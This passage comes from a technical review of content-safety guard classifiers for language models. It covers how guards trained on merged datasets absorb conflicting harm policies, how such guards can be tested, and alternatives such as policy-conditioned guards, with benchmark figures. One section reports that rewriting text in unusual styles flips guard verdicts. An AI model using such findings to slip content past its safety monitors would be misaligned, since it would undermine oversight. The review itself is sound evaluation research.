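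It can also disadvantage guards that need a policy stating what to look for. The researchers gave Google's ShieldGemma only its "Dangerous Content" policy on every benchmark, and the 9-billion-parameter version caught 26% of the harmful texts with a precision of 89%. Recall was probably low partly because the guard was given a policy for one kind of harm but tested on all of them. Google's own evaluation in *ShieldGemma* (2024) used OpenAI's definitions on the OpenAI benchmark, and on ToxicChat it used the highest of the guard's scores for six kinds of harm.

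Meta's *Llama Guard* (2023) took the opposite approach and put each benchmark's taxonomy in the guard's instructions. On OpenAI Moderation, it measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds. The guard scored 0.837 with its own taxonomy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 when descriptions and a few examples of each category were added. OpenAI's moderation model scored 0.856. Examples can show a guard how severe a text must be to count as harmful, which may be why they helped more than the categories did.

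In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) judged each guard by its own definition of harm. They ran several guards on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts from Polish users. When any guard flagged a prompt, two annotators judged it separately under every guard's taxonomy, and a third settled disagreements. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Guard | Prompts flagged | Unsafe by the guard's own definition | Precision |
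|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard 0.1B v1.1 | 85 | 66 | 77.65% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 31.55% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 13.62% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 537 | 42 | 7.82% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 581 | 66 | 11.36% |

By this standard, about 86% of the larger Llama Guard's flags were mistakes under its own policy. A difference between policies can't explain that, so the guard has learned a much broader concept of harm than its documentation describes, at least in Polish. Merged labels are one possible cause, but the guard's weaker performance in Polish is a more obvious one. The annotators also had to interpret other teams' definitions and may have read some more narrowly than intended.

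The method can't measure recall, because nobody annotated the prompts that every guard passed. Bielik Guard and Qwen3Guard each have 66 correct flags, but Qwen3Guard's policy covers more kinds of harm, so more of the prompts may have violated that policy. A guard could also get perfect precision by flagging one blatantly harmful prompt and passing the rest.

### A procedure for testing a finished guard

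None of these protocols can distinguish a guard that has learned a mixture of policies from one that has learned a single consistent but unsuitable policy. Four steps together could, but no published study appears to have run all four on the same guard.

| Step | Result that would suggest a mixture | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Score each source separately | Too strict by some sources' labels and too lenient by others' | Common practice |
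| Relabel one shared sample under every source policy | The guard follows different policies on different kinds of text | Partly tried |
| Rewrite texts in another source's style | Verdicts move towards that source's label | Tried only with other kinds of rewriting |
| Compare scores on disputed and undisputed texts | Middling scores gather where the policies conflict | Proposal |

Fomin's results are a good argument for scoring each source separately. He removed from a classifier's input the 16 directions that best identified the source dataset, then tested the classifier on datasets it had not trained on. Average accuracy fell by only 1.75 points, but accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another.

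Kang and colleagues scored 19 guards on each field separately, using texts written to test that field's own policies. WildGuard's F1 ranged from 55.0 on code generation to 86.5 on finance, and Llama Guard 3 8B's ranged from 13.8 on code generation to 81.6 on cybersecurity. Because the topics change along with the policies, a team can use uneven scores to decide which fields to investigate, but not to identify the cause.

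Missing outputs and unstable results can also cause differences in scores, so a team should rule them out before attributing a difference to the labels. *DynaGuard* (2025) measured an F1 of 64.5 for NVIDIA's guard on WildGuard's test, where NVIDIA had reported 77.5. Many of the guard's outputs had a verdict for the user's message but none for the response. The paper also found that, over repeated tests on existing benchmarks, ShieldGemma's F1 had a standard deviation of 5 to 11 points, while WildGuard's stayed below 2.

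**Relabelling a shared sample** is the most useful step for identifying a mixture. The team draws texts at random from all its sources, hides their origin, and has annotators label every text under each source's policy. Wherever two policies disagree on a text, the guard's verdict matches exactly one of them.

Suppose the guard agrees with policy A on half of the disputed texts and with policy B on the other half. It might have learned a mixture, or it might be guessing. The team can find out which by grouping the texts by kind. If the guard agrees with A on nearly all the drug questions and with B on nearly all the insults, it is not guessing. The formula for pooled labels also predicts which policy the guard should follow in each group. A team that still has its training pool can write down these predictions before running the test.

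The sample has to be large. If the policies disagree on 15% of 1,000 texts, a share near 50% measured on those 150 texts has a margin of error of about 8 points, even before the texts are split into groups. Oversampling topics on which the written policies differ would help.

*CourtGuard* (2026) comes closest to this step. In its system, language models argue over whether a response breaks a written policy. The paper used this system to audit 1,785 items from eight benchmarks under the MLCommons and OpenAI policies, and changed a label only if three people all agreed with the system. This changed 14.67% of the labels in the BeaverTails sample and 14.44% in the ToxicChat sample. According to the paper, many changes reflect different policies rather than mistakes, and some ToxicChat items had no chatbot response to judge.

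People reviewed only the items on which the system disagreed with the benchmark, so every changed label moved towards the system's verdict. The system's main version gained 92 correct answers from the audit, compared with 70 for WildGuard and 54 for Llama Guard 3 8B. The audit shows that changing the policy can affect many labels, but it does not rank the guards fairly. It also used one combined target policy, but a test for mixtures needs a separate label for each source.

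*Case as Judge* (2026) has a dataset suitable for this test. Expert moderators labelled 50,000 public posts for content that sets men and women against each other. A later policy revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts without changing their text, so each of those posts has two labels from written policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* applies the same idea to images and counts a pair of verdicts as correct only if the guard changes its verdict when the policy changes. That score suits guards that read a policy, but a guard with a fixed definition would always fail because it gives the same verdict both times.

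Relabelling can miss a guard whose policy depends on a text's style, because each text appears in only one style. The team could rewrite disputed texts from one source in the style of another and count how many verdicts change.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tried a general version of this test on six guards. They had a language model paraphrase chatbot responses and counted an original as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" received a safety score of 0.98, while "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" received 0.41. Among responses that a guard scored as clearly safe, fewer than 1% flipped. Among those scored between 0.25 and 0.75, 24% to 83% flipped, depending on the guard.

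More distinctive styles had a larger effect. Rewriting responses as Shakespeare, legalese, melodrama or pirate talk raised the rate of flips among clearly safe responses from 0.25% to 6.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 0.06% to 18.9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Training the guards to score paraphrases alike reduced flips overall, but on these unfamiliar styles it raised the rates further, to 10.0% and 26.9% respectively.

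These flips show that style affects a guard's verdicts, but not that the guard has linked a style to a policy. The guard may simply be fragile, in which case rewriting should also change its verdicts on texts about which all the policies agree, and the changes should go in no particular direction. If it has learned which policy goes with which style, the changes should be concentrated in the disputed texts and move towards the label of the source being imitated. The team should also paraphrase each text within its original style, to measure the effect of rewriting alone, and have annotators confirm that the new version deserves the same label under each policy.

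*False Sense of Security* (2025) ran the reverse test on probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. It kept the structure of harmful prompts but replaced the harmful content with harmless content. In one set-up, the probes were right about at least 99% of the original prompts but only 18% to 37% of the harmless versions, and they flagged the rest as harmful. Probes are much simpler than guards, so the size of the effect may differ in guards.

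One test is to check the guard's middling scores. Under the formula for pooled labels, policy conflicts should produce scores well away from 0 and 1, but not necessarily near 0.5. In the earlier three-source example, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

Real guards rarely produce such informative scores. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. Of the guards tested, WildGuard was the best calibrated on prompts, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 14.4 percentage points. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard remain among the best classifiers but have less reliable confidence estimates.

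Guards that write out their reasoning are worse for this purpose. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1, while a guard trained to give only the label had an average calibration error of 4.3%. By the time a reasoning guard gives its verdict, its written reasoning has already determined it. The team could instead run the guard many times on each text, with some randomness, and use the share of "unsafe" verdicts as the score.

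Even with usable scores, the test must compare disputed texts with undisputed texts that are about equally hard. Disagreement among the annotators from the relabelling step can measure difficulty, since a text that divides people applying the same policy is hard regardless of the other policies. If disputed texts still get more middling scores, conflicting labels are a plausible cause. A lack of middling scores would not rule out a mixture, because a guard that applies different policies to different styles gives each text a score near one extreme, and the inconsistency appears only when someone rewrites a text in another style.

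## What can replace the single merged label?

A team whose guard has learned a mixture of policies can relabel the merged data under one policy, give the guard a separate output for each source, or include the policy in the guard's input. The last two options require a record of which source each row came from, which is missing if the merged data has only safe/unsafe labels.

### Relabelling the pool under one policy

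Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, relabelled the data for a commercial guard that checks text, images and audio for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and prompt injection. They gathered public datasets, including ToxicChat and the WildGuardMix test set, added private company data, and mapped the original labels by hand to "passed" or "failed". Many of those labels were based on keywords instead of meaning, so they had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, reason about each item and propose a label, and they checked samples of its changes.

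| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 48,218 | 17,004 |
| Teacher disagreed with the original label | 20.9% | 20.3% |
| Changes from "passed" to "failed" | 341 | 1,353 |
| Changes from "failed" to "passed" | 9,738 | 2,104 |

Almost 97% of the changes to text labels went from "failed" to "passed". Avinash and colleagues count these as false positives in the original data. Many probably were, but a teacher with a more lenient policy than the sources would produce the same pattern. To tell these two explanations apart, annotators would have to label a sample under a written policy without seeing the teacher's answer.

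For images, the researchers kept every original "failed" label, so none of the 2,104 changes towards "passed" took effect. An image therefore fails if either its original label or Gemini's label is "failed", while a text fails only if Gemini's label is "failed". As a result, the guard learns a stricter rule for images than for text, even though Gemini reviewed both.

The 48,218 texts are the training and test sets combined, so Gemini relabelled the test data too. Protect's test scores therefore largely measure how closely its labels match those of Gemini, its teacher model.

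*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) calls the teacher "a ceiling", because its blind spots pass to every model that learns from it. In one part of the training data, only 13 of 25,997 unsafe labels had two categories. After training, a student model that writes out its verdict never gave two categories on the test benchmark. GuardZoo's labels show that unsafe texts often belong to several categories, so the student probably learned from the teacher to give only one.

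Relabelling all the data under one new policy settles every boundary conflict by choosing a side, and it closes scope gaps for any harm the policy covers. The model also gains much less from recognising which dataset a text came from, although a dataset's style still predicts the label if most of its texts are unsafe. The policy is still fixed in the labels, so a developer who later changes it has to relabel the data and retrain the model.

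Filtering takes less work. For *Shieldstral*, a guard built on a 3-billion-parameter Mistral model, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) dropped rows where a language model disagreed with the dataset's label. This removes clear labelling mistakes, but it also removes rows where the source's policy differs from the language model's, so the remaining data shifts towards the language model's unwritten policy.

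### A separate output for each source

Suppose a guard has one shared body and two outputs, q_A(x) and q_B(x), which estimate the probability that text x is unsafe under policy A and under policy B. The training loss for one row is

L = m_A ℓ(y_A, q_A) + m_B ℓ(y_B, q_B),

where ℓ is the log loss, y_A is A's label, and m_A is 1 if source A labelled the row and 0 if it didn't. The terms for B work the same way.

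For example, A might label a question about how burglars choose houses as safe, while B has no label for it. If the outputs are q_A = 0.2 and q_B = 0.9, the loss is −log 0.8 = 0.22. It has no term for q_B, so it doesn't push B's score up or down. Counting the missing label as "safe" would add −log 0.1 = 2.30 and push B's score down, which is how plain merging made entity taggers miss names. If B labels similar questions as unsafe, q_A can settle near 0 and q_B near 1, whereas a single output would settle on an average.

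If B's taxonomy leaves out drugs, this version still trains B's output, through B's rows, to label drug requests safe. Using one output per harm category avoids this, with m set to 0 whenever a source's taxonomy doesn't cover the category. *OMNIA Faster R-CNN* (2018) used a similar mask for object detection. When a region of an image might contain an object of an unannotated type, it leaves both that type and "background" out of part of the loss, so the detector isn't penalised for finding the object.

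No published guard appears to use this loss on pooled source datasets. The closest is the guard for conversations about images in *SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on 1.5 million examples. Three existing guards labelled every request and response. *SafeAtlas-VL* then froze the main model and trained a separate small output to copy each guard, averaging the three losses. The averaged loss skips rows that concern only an image, because the three guards did not label them.

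| Guard that the output copies | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 86.8% | 0.77 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 80.8% | 0.62 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 90.2% | 0.75 |

These figures, which are for the largest model, show that one shared model can learn several standards at once. The task was easier than training on pooled source datasets, because each request or response had all three labels, while a pooled row usually has only one.

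The outputs also copy the guards' mistakes. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so it judged requests about pictures without seeing the pictures, and the output that imitates it learns to do the same. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the guards may disagree because they differ in ability as well as in criteria.

They also combined the three guards' verdicts into five levels, from "safe core" to "unsafe core". In their ablation, switching from binary labels to these levels improved results more than any later refinement of the scoring. This is some evidence that disagreement between guards is worth keeping as a training signal.

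Protect instead separates its four categories by training a small set of added weights for each, using only that category's data. A text collected for privacy is therefore never used as a safe example when training the sexism check. The application then has to run every check it wants on each text.

If a guard model has a separate output for each source, recognising the source no longer helps it predict the label, because each output learns from one source. But an output trained only on one source's style may do badly on texts in other styles. Somebody also has to decide which output to act on, and every new policy needs labelled examples.

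### Putting the policy in the input

A policy-conditioned guard receives the policy P along with the text. Its ideal score is the share of unsafe labels among similar texts that annotators judged under P. If each source has its own policy P_s, this becomes

g(x, P_s) = f_s(x),

and the conflict between sources disappears from the training data.

However, a tag with only the words "dataset A" would have the same effect. A guard can do well in training by treating each policy as the name of a dataset and ignoring its content. The difference between doing this and applying the policy appears only when somebody supplies a new policy or edits an old one.

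In *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging result for pooling. They trained small classifiers for one policy each, then a single classifier on data from many policies, with a description of the relevant policy before each prompt. They compared the two approaches with synthetic and with real fine-tuning data. The table averages their F1 scores by type of test set.

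| Test sets | One policy, synthetic data | Many policies, synthetic data | One policy, real data | Many policies, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (2) | 86.4 | 94.1 | 86.7 | 93.6 |
| Toxicity (2) | 85.7 | 97.7 | 84.1 | 97.9 |
| Content safety (3) | 76.6 | 83.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| All seven | 82.0 | 90.5 | 84.2 | 90.3 |

The many-policy classifier scores 6 to 8 points higher overall, so pooling seems harmless, at least when the rule is visible. Its benefit for conflicting harm taxonomies is less clear. Those conflicts matter most for the three content-safety sets (Aegis, OpenAI Moderation and BeaverTails), where the gain with real data was less than half a point.

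The comparison also can't isolate the effect of pooling. Only the many-policy classifier had extra training on a million synthetic examples, which covered 251,000 policies, and it used additional training objectives. Its training input included a written rationale too, and the example printed in the paper states the verdict. The comparison lacks a control classifier with the same extra training but no policy description.

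Developers can write policies for datasets that never had a proper one, as Calvi and colleagues did for Shieldstral's training data. They gave each dataset its own instructions, which set a strict, moderate or lenient standard, and turned its categories into yes/no questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" This produced 45.2 million text examples. The instructions stay roughly constant within a dataset, so they could easily serve as a tag identifying it.

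Their ablation suggests this is partly what happened. They tested the guard on a new taxonomy, where each question separates one harm from a closely related one. After training on the public datasets alone, it caught 46% of violations and had an F1 of 61.1. About 62% of the test items were violations, so flagging every item would have given an F1 of about 77.

Calvi and colleagues then added 4.4 million generated examples in which the same text appears with two questions, one answered "yes" and the other "no". Recall rose to 95% and F1 to 84.4. A guard can't answer both questions correctly by recognising the dataset or detecting harm in general, so it has to use the question. *PolicyShiftGuard* pairs rows in the same way for images, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) uses reinforcement learning so that a guard can reject an image under one policy and pass it under another.

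Shieldstral's pipeline also creates "no" answers by pairing harmful texts from public datasets with questions about categories missing from their labels. These answers may be wrong if the annotators never had that category to choose from, because the missing label then reflects the dataset's scope rather than a judgment about the text.

Ghosh and colleagues tried a much smaller change for Aegis 2.0. They mixed in 1,080 conversations from a "topic-following" dataset, in which a chatbot must follow rules about what it may discuss and decline to discuss anything else. They then tested the guard on four categories left out of its training policy.

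| New category | F1, Aegis 2.0 only | F1, with topic-following data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Requests for explicit images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

All four improved even though the training data isn't about safety, which suggests that following a written rule is partly a general skill. However, the test prompts were synthetic, and the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy already includes "unauthorized advice", so three of the categories may not have been entirely new to the guard.

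### Does the guard follow the policy it receives?

Developers can choose from several open policy-conditioned guards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in versions with 20 and 120 billion parameters, according to *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026). *RePolicy* lists IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and DynaGuard, and *SingGuard* (2026) introduces one that handles text and images. On Shieldstral's test of new categories, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1, 94.1, against 91.3 for the finished version of Shieldstral. That gpt-oss-safeguard model is nearly seven times as large as Shieldstral and writes out its reasoning before giving its answer.

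Results are worse on tests that edit the policy. When *LPG* removed the whole policy, accuracy fell by 12 to 20 points and the models labeled almost everything safe, so they depend on having a policy. But DynaGuard-8B usually kept its verdict when only the violated rule was removed. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered its accuracy on another test from 81.7% to 74.2%.

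LPG trained its guard on BeaverTails, Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and other datasets. It rewrote each taxonomy as a list of rules and gave every example a different list. The guard reached 96.9% accuracy on the benchmark that matched its training data most closely. On a harder benchmark with reordered and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, against 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. Varying the lists in training was meant to help the guard handle such changes, but it did little.

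*CourtGuard* keeps the policy outside the model. It searches policy documents for passages relevant to a chatbot's response, then has one language model argue that the response is a threat and another defend it, normally for two rounds. A judge rates the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of 5 or 6 means "unsafe", and 4 means "borderline". A clear violation that would be hard to act on can score 3 + 1 and be rated "borderline", so the verdict doesn't depend on the written policy alone.

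Across the paper's benchmarks, CourtGuard's best version averaged an F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.84 for WildGuard and 0.78 for gpt-oss-safeguard-20B. The paper also swapped in Wikipedia's vandalism policy and tested the systems on 100 edits. CourtGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard each got 90 right, while the model behind CourtGuard got 86 right on its own. The four-edit difference is too small to show that the debate helped, but the result does show that a capable language model can apply an unfamiliar policy fairly well.

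### Moderating Bluesky under its own policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky under its moderation policy, with substantial agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.81). A quarter of the posts were a random sample, of which 2.7% were unsafe. Another quarter came from verified organisations, none of which were unsafe.

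The researchers ran Llama Guard 4 first with its own taxonomy and then with Bluesky's full policy. They gave the same policy to Shieldstral and to a general-purpose model related to each guard.

| Model and policy | Random posts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, own policy | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky policy | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 4.5% |
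| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky policy | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky policy | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 7.3% |
| Mistral general model, Bluesky policy | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.35 | 1.6% |

Supplying the policy helped Llama Guard flag fewer harmless posts and catch slightly more harmful ones. Its F1 also rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated, and from 0.53 to 0.58 on similar posts that Bluesky had left alone. It still missed half of the unsafe random posts, while Llama 4 Scout, the general model, missed only a sixth with the same instructions. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on a fixed taxonomy limits how far a prompt can steer a guard.

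Shieldstral has the opposite problem. It flagged about a third of the safe posts in the random sample, though it also caught nearly every unsafe one. On the posts that Bluesky had already moderated, most of which were unsafe, it scored almost the same as the general model (0.91 each). A team that tested it only on mostly harmful texts would not have noticed the over-flagging.

Several things besides the policy could contribute to the failure. Both guards were trained mainly on chatbot safety material, not social media posts. Scout is much larger than Llama Guard 4. Shieldstral was trained on short questions, while Bluesky's policy runs to about 3,000 words. A stricter threshold might also remove some of Shieldstral's false alarms. The study therefore shows that these two guards don't adapt well to this platform, but not how much of the failure comes from their training labels.

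General models did best with a detailed policy. Compared with short definitions alone, adding rules for what each label covers and excludes roughly halved the number of posts they flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 on the random posts, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. Some safety datasets provide only a list of category names, which would be a poor policy to put in a guard's input.

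Even with a full policy, some boundary conflicts will return as different interpretations of it. Two of the general models often applied the same rules differently, for example when one labeled a post rude and the other labeled it safe. When two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such cases, their agreement was low (kappa = 0.27).

### The cost, and the case for one label

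Following a policy takes time, especially if the guard reasons about it first. In LPG's measurements on a single graphics card, DynaGuard-4B took 0.23 seconds per text, LPG's guard took 0.75, and a general model that wrote out its reasoning took 8.4. CourtGuard needs several long outputs for each verdict. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by first choosing the relevant part of a large policy and then classifying the text under it.

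Other methods take less work and still give users some control. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets each request specify which categories to detect and how sensitive to be. For instance, a creative-writing site can switch off the political category. The site can't change what the category means, so this helps only if the developer kept the categories separate and their definitions suit the user.

For many applications, one label is still a reasonable choice. If every source gives a text the same verdict, merging the labels preserves that verdict. Sexual content involving minors comes close to this case, since the policies that cover it all forbid it. A fixed guard is also quick to run and easy to test, and nobody can weaken it by writing a careless policy. WildGuard came within 0.02 of CourtGuard's average F1 without debate or retrieval.

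The case for a merged label is much weaker outside the harms that the sources were meant to cover. When Kang and colleagues tested guards on policies from particular industries, Microsoft's Azure filter and OpenAI's older text moderation service caught none of the unsafe finance examples. A sensible compromise might be to use a guard trained on the merged label for harms on which the policies agree and a policy-conditioned guard for the rest, though no published study seems to have compared this combination with either guard alone.

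| Alternative | Boundary conflict | Scope gap | Source shortcut | Lost category | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel under one policy | Settled in favour of that policy | Closed for harms it covers | Reduced | Restored if the teacher assigns categories | The teacher's errors; relabelling after each change |
| One output per source | Both answers kept | Remains within each source | Reduced, but each output knows one style | Not restored | Someone must choose an output |
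| One output per category, with a mask | Remains if sources define the category differently | Closed if any source covers the harm | Remains | Kept | Needs a crosswalk and coverage records |
| Policy in the input | Resolved if the guard follows the policy | Closed only if training leaves out unasked questions | Remains if the policy acts as a tag | Kept if the policy names categories | Slower; needs detailed policies and contrasting examples |
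| Categories and threshold set per request | Helps only where conflicts are about severity | Remains | Remains | Kept | Definitions stay fixed |
| One merged label | Averaged | Learned as safe | Remains | Lost | Cheapest; suits harms on which policies agree |
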